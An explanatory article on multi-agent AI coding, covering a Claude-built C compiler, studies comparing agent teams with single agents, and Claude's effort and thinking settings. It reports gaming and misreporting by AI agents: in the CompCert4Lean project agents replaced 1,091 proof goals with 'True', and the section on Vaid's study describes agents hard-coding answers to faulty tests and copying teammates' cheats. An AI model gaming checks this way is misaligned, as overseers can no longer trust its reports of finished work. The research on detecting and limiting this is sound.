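Regehr (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that test compilers with randomly generated C programs. Another user had already reported that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines of C and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 programs from each tool found no further mistranslations.

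Eleven small repairs were enough, which they would not have been if the agents had built the compiler entirely around their tests. Regehr says it was far from certain that so few repairs would be enough. However, the random programs use only part of the C language. The bugs were also basic, mostly confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Regehr would expect them from someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and thinks people who work on production compilers wouldn't find this one useful even as a prototype.

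Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found a different weakness. The compiler handled many rare features of C but accepted programs it should have rejected, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record of data. The reviewer blamed the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. Carlini's tests may have contributed just as much, because building working programs like SQLite and Linux can't show that a compiler accepts broken ones.

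### Why the tests had to be nearly perfect

Carlini's main lesson was that the tests must be almost perfect, because otherwise Claude solves the wrong problem. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He collected high-quality test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, and added new tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added a system that tested changes automatically and enforced stricter rules on what agents could submit.

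He also had to design the test output for a model instead of a person. Long output fills the context window, so the tests printed at most a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Each error appeared on one line with its cause and the word ERROR, so an agent could find it with a text search.

Agents can't tell how much time has passed, and left alone they would spend hours running tests. Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could see whether its latest change had broken something. If the samples were independent, sixteen samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests, so the fast option could not fully replace complete runs.

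Two later projects show how a test can mislead an agent. In *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), one Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote a tiny operating system along with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. Of the 113 defects, 45 produced no error message. One of these made programs calculate the wrong position for items in a list. The test still passed because it stored and read the items at the same wrong positions. The agent discovered the bug only when a program had to read a list that Linux had written.

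In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used parallel agents to translate a C compiler with a mathematical proof of its correctness from one proof language to another. The translated code built successfully even though the agents had replaced 1,091 of the statements to be proved with the word "True", which is trivial to prove. The successful build did not reveal this, but other agents caught it by comparing the translation with the original, before anyone had spent much effort on the proofs.

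### How clean-room and unsupervised was it?

Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while writing it. Programmers usually reserve the term for work by people who haven't seen the code they are reproducing, and by that standard the label is wrong. According to Lattner, the code of GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang, was clearly in Claude's training data, and Claude effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. Other observers had found headers and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions.

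It is harder to say how much Claude copied. Shape of Code searched for some of the compiler's comments and found no matches elsewhere. This is evidence against word-for-word copying of those passages, but a translation into Rust could easily have new comments. Lattner does not object to learning from earlier compilers, as he did from GCC, but thinks the case raises difficult questions about where learning ends and copying begins.

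The other dispute is over how much the human did. A critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel problem. According to the README, a human wrote tests but never worked with Claude interactively to debug the code or comment on its quality. These accounts are compatible, because Carlini left the code to the agents but watched how they failed and changed the conditions they worked under. The $20,000 doesn't include his time. A less experienced engineer might not have thought of using GCC to divide up the kernel.

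### Would one agent have done as well?

Carlini didn't run one agent alone on the same job with the same budget, so his experiment can't show how much the other 15 contributed. They almost certainly saved time, since one agent spending at the same rate as each of the sixteen would have needed about 32 weeks to use up $20,000.

It is much less clear whether the sixteen agents produced a better compiler than a single agent would have. One agent working alone would have had no merge conflicts and no other agents overwriting its fixes, and it could have done the reviewing and cleanup in turn. But with no other agent checking the code from session to session, it might have kept a bad design for longer. It is also not known how much of the $20,000 was spent on duplicated work. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares sequential work with Claude Code's actual agent teams, but on far smaller programs.

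In Monperrus's project, one agent using a newer model wrote a compiler, assembler and linker in 6.2 hours of agent activity. The three programs can compile themselves without an outside assembler or linker, but they total only 6,430 lines and handle just the parts of C that the project itself uses. The human had to type "go", "proceed" or something similar 14 times because the agent kept stopping between phases.

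In June 2026, Desai, Hu and colleagues published *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 long software tasks. One task was to write a C compiler in Rust, which was checked with 896 comparisons against GCC. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness they tested succeeded in more than 30% of attempts across the benchmark. The agents had between two and ten hours per task, far less than Carlini's two weeks. Nearly all the failures the researchers analyzed in detail involved inadequate checking by the agent, which fits Carlini's experience.

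Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the later project closest in scale in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*. Their agents, running on the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, took 123.4 hours to write a C compiler in 219,676 lines of Rust. Model usage cost $44.38, while Carlini paid about 450 times as much. Unlike his agents, theirs had managers that divided up the work and reviewed it. The compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite and 93 of 100 Csmith programs. The other seven programs timed out, as they did with Clang. But the agents didn't have to build Linux, where all 16 of Carlini's got stuck, so the two prices are for different work.

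## When do several agents do better than one?

Carlini's compiler project did not include a single-agent run, but later studies compared one agent with several on smaller programs. On typical coding tasks, extra agents either raised scores by a few percentage points or lowered them, usually at 1.5 to 4 times the cost. Extra agents helped most on long, hard tasks and on work that splits into independent parts.

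Only one of these studies, *When Parallelism Pays Off*, ran Claude Code's agent teams. The others used subagents, separate Claude Code sessions or custom harnesses, which resemble agent teams to different degrees.

### A simple model of time and tokens

The time a team of n agents needs is roughly

T(n) = S + P/n + c(n − 1)

S is the time for work that has to happen in sequence, such as planning and final testing. P is the time one agent would need for the work that can be split. Each extra agent adds c, the time spent briefing it, exchanging messages and fitting its work to everyone else's.

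Token use has no term that shrinks as the team grows:

K(n) = W + k(n − 1)

W is what one agent would use. Each extra agent adds k because it loads the project's instructions, reads its briefing and opens files that other agents have already read.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two jobs would each take one agent 130 minutes and 2 million tokens. The first is a review of many separate files, with S = 10, P = 120, c = 2 and k = 0.2 million. The second is a change to a central part of a program, with S = 70, P = 60, c = 8 and k = 0.8 million.

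| Agents | Review: minutes | Review: tokens | Central change: minutes | Central change: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 2.0M | 130 | 2.0M |
| 3 | 54 | 2.4M | 106 | 3.6M |
| 5 | 42 | 2.8M | 114 | 5.2M |
| 8 | 39 | 3.4M | 134 | 7.6M |
| 16 | 48 | 5.0M | 194 | 14.0M |

Three agents finish the review in less than half the time one agent takes, and use 20% more tokens. On the central change, three agents save 24 minutes but use 80% more tokens, and eight agents are slower than one. The fastest team has about √(P/c) agents, which is eight for the review and three for the central change.

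*When Parallelism Pays Off* uses a more detailed version of this model, which adds the length of the longest chain of sequential work and a penalty for each dependency between agents. Coordination overhead then depends on how the user or the lead divides the job, as well as on the number of agents. Two teams of four can have very different overhead if only one of them assigns closely related files to the same agent.

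Both versions leave out quality, but the experiments show that a team's program often works worse than a single agent's.

### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, and three for a job with 15 independent tasks. According to its documentation, token costs grow linearly with the number of teammates, while each added teammate saves less time. Anthropic advises against using a team for routine, sequential or closely connected work. Its suggested range fits the invented jobs above, where the review gains little from more than five agents and the central change is fastest with three. However, Anthropic gives no measurements to support the range.

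Waiting can also cost money, because Claude Code keeps an in-process teammate's prompt cache for only five minutes by default. If a teammate waits ten minutes for another agent's task, the whole conversation has to be processed again at the uncached price on its next request. Users can extend the cache to an hour, but Anthropic charges more for the longer storage.

*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) gives the same range but makes a much stronger claim, that three focused agents consistently outperform one agent working three times as long. If so, a team would be the better choice even at equal cost. Osmani supports this claim with demonstrations rather than a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) is more cautious and recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

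### More agents or just more tokens?

Anthropic's early evidence for multi-agent systems came from a research system it described in 2025, in which a lead agent handed parts of a question to other agents. According to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*, the system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. But Anthropic also reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). Much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

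A fairer test gives one agent the same budget as the group. Tran and Kiela (2026) ran this test in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat groups across several model families. Tran and Kiela attribute this to information lost when agents pass findings to one another, since a message can't contain more information about the question than the sender had. They expect groups to do better when a single agent makes poor use of a long or cluttered context, which is a common problem in long coding sessions.

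"Equal budget" can mean several things, though. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would therefore mostly penalize a group of agents for reading the same prompts several times, while matching only thinking tokens would leave out much of the cost. At Opus 4.6's launch prices, reading 57 tokens costs slightly more than writing one, even if all 57 come from the cache.

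#### Coding agents at equal cost

Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing costs in dollars. They used Codex on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library to match a written specification. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run. The agent either worked alone or could launch up to 20 subagents, and hidden tests determined its score. Costs in the table use GPT-5.6 Sol's rates for all three models.

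| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% for $3.02 | 70.6% for $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% for $5.69 | 77.4% for $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% for $1.77 | 71.0% for $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% for $5.50 | 84.2% for $14.30 |

When the researchers compared a single agent with a group at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better, which contradicts Osmani's claim for these tasks. Even the small gains are uncertain, because two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and one task accounted for more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol. Subagents saved about seven minutes per task on NL2Repo but no time on ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol.

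The gain was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks. On 16 of them, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. The researchers then gave a single agent one added instruction, to try out every part of the original program before writing code and to check its own version against the results. This raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The subagents seem to have helped mainly by checking work that the single agent would have left unchecked. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, and subagents added only 2.8 points to its score.

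Groups fared better in very long runs. On three hard tasks, the researchers let a single agent work for up to 20 hours and compared it with a group at equal cost. The group did clearly better on one task, about as well on another and worse on the third. On the third task, the main agent had added an error check that rejected valid programs, then tested it with 27 programs that were all too short to reveal the mistake.

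A long-running single agent also made faster progress after the researchers cleared its conversation and let it continue from the existing code. In all six comparisons, it was ahead of an uncleared agent over the next hour. Carlini's loop also started each new session with a cleared conversation and the existing code, so some of the apparent benefit of a team may have come from fresh context.

Lyu and colleagues repeated part of the study with Claude Code and Opus 5.5, again using subagents rather than agent teams. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the score fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, mostly because of one task. Each figure comes from a single run per task.

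With older Claude models, whether a team did better than one agent depended on the model and its instructions. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. With minimal guidance, Opus 4.7 almost never delegated, and its score did not change. With fuller instructions, its teams gained 4.3 to 6.3 percentage points at 1.7 to 2 times the cost. Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams cost about twice as much as one agent and did no better.

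#### Short tasks, long tasks and time limits

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 354 tasks and 2,124 runs at a cost of about $20,800. The researchers tested Codex, Kimi Code and Claude Code. In Claude Code, they used Opus 5 and Dynamic Workflow, a feature in which the main agent writes a script that starts subagents in stages.

The results depended heavily on the length of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes one known problem in an existing program, Claude Code solved 83% of the tasks alone and 59% with subagents. On LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks, it solved two of 28 alone and six with subagents. Across all tasks, the three products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with subagents as alone. Parallel work was slower on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

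To explain this, the researchers read all 1,062 runs with subagents turned on and found coordination failures in 650. The most common was starting so many subagents that the run used up its budget. In one example, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing DNA sequences. It started 20 subagents after 17.5 minutes and waited for all of them to finish, but only two did before the time limit. The main agent never combined or tested the code, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

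Subagents may look worse under tight time limits than they would to a user who can wait longer. In this study, Claude Code scored under 2% on ProgramBench both with and without subagents, in runs that averaged 39 minutes. It scored above 90% in Lyu and colleagues' replication, which allowed up to four hours but also used a newer model and a different sample of tasks.

### The one study of agent teams

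*When Parallelism Pays Off* tested agent teams on 28 Python projects, with three runs per project. On the 18 larger projects, teams took an average of 680 seconds and cost $0.38, while a single agent took 2,756 seconds and cost $1.03. But the teams passed 16.3% of the tests, compared with 20.1% for the single agent. On the ten smaller projects, teams were a third faster but passed 54.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% for the single agent.

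The project-by-project results suggest that many of the team runs failed completely, rather than trading quality for speed as the researchers conclude. On the database library tinydb, teams passed an average of 67.3 of 204 tests, while the single agent averaged 110. The standard deviation for teams was 95.2, which fits one run that passed 202 tests and two that passed none. On another project, the team runs cost two cents each and passed no tests, so they probably stopped almost immediately.

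The study also ran Claude Code on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini instead of a Claude model, and the single agent used a different harness, OpenHands. A poor match between model and harness could explain both the failed runs and the low average cost. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well agent teams work with Opus 4.6 or its successors.

The study gives better evidence on how to divide a job, because three of its setups shared a harness. Giving each file to a separate agent raised the pass rate on the larger projects from 20.1% to 23.3% but cost 60% more. The researchers' own system, Co-Coder, kept closely related files with one agent and started each file only after the files it depended on were ready. It passed 34.1% of the tests in less than half the single agent's time and for 35% less money. Users of agent teams could try something similar by asking the lead to assign each group of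 related files to one agent and to record the dependencies between files.

### When agents change connected code

A lead agent can't always divide the work cleanly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigned two agents one feature each. The features were compatible but required changes to overlapping code. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

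*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with Claude Code and Opus 4.8. Each task had two requests. In some tasks, the obvious ways of meeting them conflicted, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. In others, the two pieces of code had to work together through a shared interface. The table shows how often the final program met both requests.

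| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| One agent gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Same, but each also knows the other's request | 56% | 83% |

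Messages alone helped little. The agents did much better when each had the full text of the other's request, though on conflicting requests this used 2.74 times as many tokens as one agent. Agent teams have an advantage here because the lead is given the whole job and can tell each teammate what the others are building. These results suggest that it should, even though this makes every briefing longer.

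When pairs failed on a shared interface, the most common reason was that their code merged cleanly but had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. This is the "coupon" and "discount" mistake from the online shop example. The experiment also differed from agent teams because each agent worked on its own copy until the end. Teammates share files, so they can see one another's changes sooner but can also overwrite them.

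Opus 4.6 seems to have been particularly weak at this kind of work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. They had a forum and a shared code repository, but did not use the agent teams feature. The 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 sets of changes and merged very few, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes, though their game, like all the others, was bad.

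Searching for security flaws is much easier to divide among agents, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't break another agent's work. In the same report, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, searched 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the separate agents had searched, and inside those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both probably found far more than repeating the separate search would have.

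### Does debate find the true cause of a bug?

Anthropic gives no test results for its claim that a theory about a bug is much more likely to be right if it survives a debate among teammates. Several agents investigating separately probably consider more explanations than one agent would, but it is less clear that they then pick the right one by debating.

Anthropic's own experiments give reason for doubt. Researchers divided the facts about a decision among four copies of a model. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent showed which option was right. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The decisions were about matters like hiring and property, not software,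 but a debugging team could fail in the same way if one teammate finds the decisive line in a log and the other four agree on a more obvious explanation.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that had chosen similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

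Agreement among agents is less informative when they share errors. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of finding the true cause. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, so it costs five times as much as one agent and is no more accurate. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one agent.

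Lyu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the gains reported for several kinds of multi-agent systems, including debate, shrank once researchers compared the systems under matched conditions. None of these experiments tested debate for debugging, so they don't refute Anthropic's claim, but it remains unproven. A better way for programmers to settle the argument than a vote is to ask each teammate for a test that fails because of its proposed cause and passes once that cause is fixed.

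### How cheating spreads through a team

Tests settle an argument only if agents don't cheat on them. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Fourteen of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

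Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. If a function was supposed to add two numbers, for example, the test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. Under the instructions, the agent could not write code for particular test inputs and had to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by making its function return 5 for 2 + 2. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

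| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The high rate in the first round came from one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team with an empty record and without that sentence. This suggests that agents took being told such code would be accepted as permission to cheat.

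Agents also learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that every correct program failed, which would explain why they copied cheats even after those were rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

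The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also put one cheater into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. With warnings from honest agents, the final share was only 12%. The cheating did not carry over to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%,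 close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Claude model, and cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So Opus 4.6 may not behave as Opus 5.5 did.

Vaid used a custom harness instead of agent teams, but teammates in Claude Code receive similar signals. They can read one another's code in the shared project, and the task list shows which tasks count as complete. A TaskCompleted hook that runs only the visible tests will pass a cheat, as Vaid's automatic check did. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For a Claude Code team, that would mean keeping some tests where the teammates can't read them.

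Osmani recommends a reviewer teammate. The reviewer would probably catch many cheats, but the rejected code could still influence any teammate that reads it. Removing that code from the shared files might help, though Vaid has not yet tested this.

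## How does Claude decide how much to think?

A developer can use more tokens on a task by adding agents or by having a single agent think for longer. With adaptive thinking, Claude chooses whether to think and for how long, and the effort level only guides that choice.

### The old and new request formats

In JSON, the format in which programs send requests to the API, an older request with a thinking budget has settings like these, from an example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*:

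```json
{
  "max_tokens": 16000,
  "thinking": { "type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 10000 }
}
```

The developer allows 10,000 tokens for thinking and 16,000 for the whole response. With adaptive thinking, the request contains no number for thinking. This version comes from AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud service:

```json
{
  "max_tokens": 16000,
  "thinking": { "type": "adaptive" },
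  "output_config": { "effort": "high" }
}
```

Opus 4.6 accepts both formats. It doesn't use extended thinking if the developer leaves out the "thinking" line.

*E1*, a paper on training models to follow effort settings, proposes controlling the relative amount of reasoning instead of a fixed number of tokens, because developers rarely know in advance how hard a problem is. The model can then use more tokens on a hard problem than on an easy one at the same setting.

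### Thinking between actions

A coding agent sends a new request at each step, so Claude decides many times in one task how much to think. Suppose a user asks Claude to find out why a login test fails after the program has run for an hour. The token counts in this example are invented.

| Request | What Claude has just received | What it does | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message | Plans the search and runs the test | 2,500 |
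| 2 | The error message | Opens the login code | 0 |
| 3 | The login code | Finds that the program never renews an expired login, and edits the file | 1,500 |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | Runs the test again | 0 |
| 5 | A passing test | Reports the fix | 0 |

In request 3, Claude thinks after it has seen the code. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking, and adaptive thinking turns it on automatically. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers using a thinking budget must turn it on with a separate beta setting. Without that setting, Claude would do all its thinking in request 1, before it had read the error message or the code.

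According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude usually does most of its thinking in the first request after a user's message. It can skip thinking in later requests that only process the result of a command, even at the highest effort levels. AWS's guide still states that Claude "always thinks" at high effort and above, but Anthropic's description is more likely to be right.

Anthropic also notes that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. An agent two hours into a job may therefore reason less about each step than it did at the start, even if its settings haven't changed. Anthropic doesn't say how large this effect is.

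A prompt's wording can also influence how much Claude thinks. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages Claude to think, and asking for a direct answer discourages it. Wording is less reliable than the effort level, though. In Anthropic's tests, a request to answer without deliberating didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Anthropic hasn't published how this choice works inside the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), shows one way it could work. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that gpt-oss's reasoning is ordinary text that follows a special marker, and that the model chooses whether to write that marker. It therefore decides whether to think in the same way as it picks its next word, without a separate program to rate the question's difficulty. Claude may work similarly.

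Another approach is to have a smaller model or a router choose how much the main model reasons. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka compares this idea to the Auto mode OpenAI offered with GPT-5, which he considers "more miss than hit".

### What the effort level controls

Anthropic introduced the effort setting with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before adaptive thinking existed. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects everything the model writes, including explanations and tool calls (the commands, file edits and other actions Claude requests). At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine operations and start work without describing a plan. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, and write fuller summaries and code comments.

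In the login example, an agent at low effort might fix the first fault it finds and reply with one line. At high effort, it might also search the rest of the program for the same mistake. The effort level can change how thoroughly Claude works even when thinking is off.

On some newer models, effort has little influence on the text the user sees. Anthropic notes that effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's. Anthropic advises developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt.

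| Level | How Claude thinks | Suggested use | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks | Simple or urgent tasks, subagents | All models with effort levels |
| Medium | Moderately, sometimes skipping simple requests | Agent work that balances quality, speed and cost | Default on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it | Complex reasoning and difficult code | Default on the other models |
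| Xhigh (added later) | More often and more deeply than at high | Coding jobs of over 30 minutes that use millions of tokens | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, but not Opus 4.6 |
| Max | Most often and most deeply, with no constraint on length | The hardest problems | Opus 4.6 and later Opus models, but not Opus 4.5 |

None of these levels corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. To set a firm limit, the developer uses max_tokens, which caps a request's total output, including thinking. If the cap is 4,000 tokens and Claude uses 3,800 for thinking, only 200 remain for the answer, which may stop mid-sentence. The developer can then raise the cap or lower the effort. Anthropic recommends raising the cap if the request needed the reasoning.

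The cap applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the cost of a whole task. An agent that makes 100 requests, each capped at 16,000 tokens, could write 1.6 million tokens, which would cost $40 at Opus 4.6's launch price. Anthropic also offers a "task budget" that guides the model over an agent's entire job, but the model can exceed it.

Lower effort usually saves time as well as money because Claude writes less, whereas fast mode makes the model write faster.

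### How models learn to follow an effort level

Anthropic has disclosed that it inserts the effort level into the prompt, but not how it trains Claude to respond to that level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on Opus 4.6's abilities and safety, mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which trains the model to produce responses that people or other models rate highly. It doesn't say whether that training penalizes long reasoning or how much thinking each level is meant to produce.

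Developers of open-weight models have revealed more, and Raschka describes two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model many examples that pair an effort label with a response of the desired length. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, minus a charge for the tokens it used. The charge is larger when the prompt asks for low effort. A simple version of the reward is

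R = C − λ(e) × n

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and λ(e) is the penalty per token at effort level e. Raschka thinks Thinking Machines Lab probably used a formula like this for its Inkling model, though the company hasn't published the exact one.

In this invented example, the model can write either 1,000 or 6,000 tokens. On a hard problem, the short attempt is correct 70% of the time and the long one 90%. On an easy problem, both are correct 99% of the time. The penalty per token is 0.00005 at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort.

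| Problem and effort | Average reward, 1,000 tokens | Average reward, 6,000 tokens | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, low effort | 0.65 | 0.60 | Short |
| Hard, high effort | 0.69 | 0.84 | Long |
| Easy, low effort | 0.94 | 0.69 | Short |
| Easy, high effort | 0.98 | 0.93 | Short |

Training with this reward would teach the model to think longer at high effort, but only when longer thinking improves its answers. That resembles the behavior Anthropic describes for adaptive thinking, though other training methods could also produce it.

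Moonshot AI used a stricter rule for Kimi K3. On simple problems with a checkable answer, a correct response normally scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that exceeded its token budget scored −1. The company trained nine specialist versions, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, and then combined their behavior in a single model. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, it alternated between training with and without a budget. A model trained only with a fixed budget can adapt so closely to short solutions that it no longer benefits from extra thinking.

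The label works only because of this training. Raschka points out that the same instruction would not have the same effect on a model that hadn't learned to follow it.

### How Anthropic charges for thinking

Anthropic bills for Claude's full reasoning, even though the API returns at most a summary of it. From Opus 4.7 onward, the API omits the summary by default, which can make the visible answer arrive sooner but doesn't reduce the bill. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking.

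Thinking also adds to the cost of later requests. Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep earlier thinking in the conversation by default, so the harness sends it back as input at every step. In the login example, the 4,000 thinking tokens would cost 10 cents as output at Opus 4.6's launch prices. Storing them in the cache would cost another 2.5 cents, and reading them would add 0.2 cents to each later request. After about 38 more requests, storing and rereading the thinking would have cost as much as producing it.

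### Why changing effort can be expensive

An agent might need high effort to plan a change and low effort to carry it out, but changing the effort level partway through a conversation can make the cached text unusable. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, explains that the API puts the effort level into the prompt ahead of the developer's content. A request can reuse the cache only if the start of its prompt exactly matches the stored one, so changing the level prevents reuse of the text that follows it.

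Anthropic demonstrates this with a script that sends Opus 5.5 the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks three questions about it. The first two requests use medium effort, which is the default, and the third uses low effort.

| Request | Effort | Tokens written to cache | Tokens read from cache | Other input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyze the tone | Medium | 3,546 | 0 | 15 |
| 2. Analyze the characters | Medium | 0 | 3,546 | 1,062 |
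| 3. Analyze the setting | Low | 3,546 | 0 | 2,706 |

The second request reads all 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third request's conversation starts with the same passage, but the API has to process it and write it to the cache again.

According to Martin, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. At Opus 4.6's launch prices, processing the passage again would cost 2.2 cents, compared with 0.18 cents to read it from the cache. For a coding conversation of 100,000 tokens, it would cost 62.5 cents instead of 5 cents. Lower effort would have to save 23,000 output tokens to make up the extra 57.5 cents, so lowering it for one or two simple steps would usually cost more than it saved.

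The simplest way to avoid this is to choose one level and keep it for the whole conversation. A developer can also ask for more or less thinking in a new message, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. Martin suggests changing levels when context compaction is about to replace most of the cached conversation anyway.

Newer models have a better solution, still in beta, in which the developer inserts a message that sets a new effort level for the turns after it. Everything before that message stays the same, so the cache still works. AWS gives the example of a conversation that starts at high effort and switches to low for a simpler follow-up question. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 support this on Anthropic's API, but Opus 4.6 does not.

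### Did more effort improve Opus 4.6's results?

Artificial Analysis's test of Opus 4.6 at max effort used 58 million output tokens, compared with 29 million for Opus 4.5. The test cost $2,486 before any discount for cached input, including $1,450 for output at the listed price. Part of the increase in tokens may come from the max level, which Opus 4.5 didn't have.

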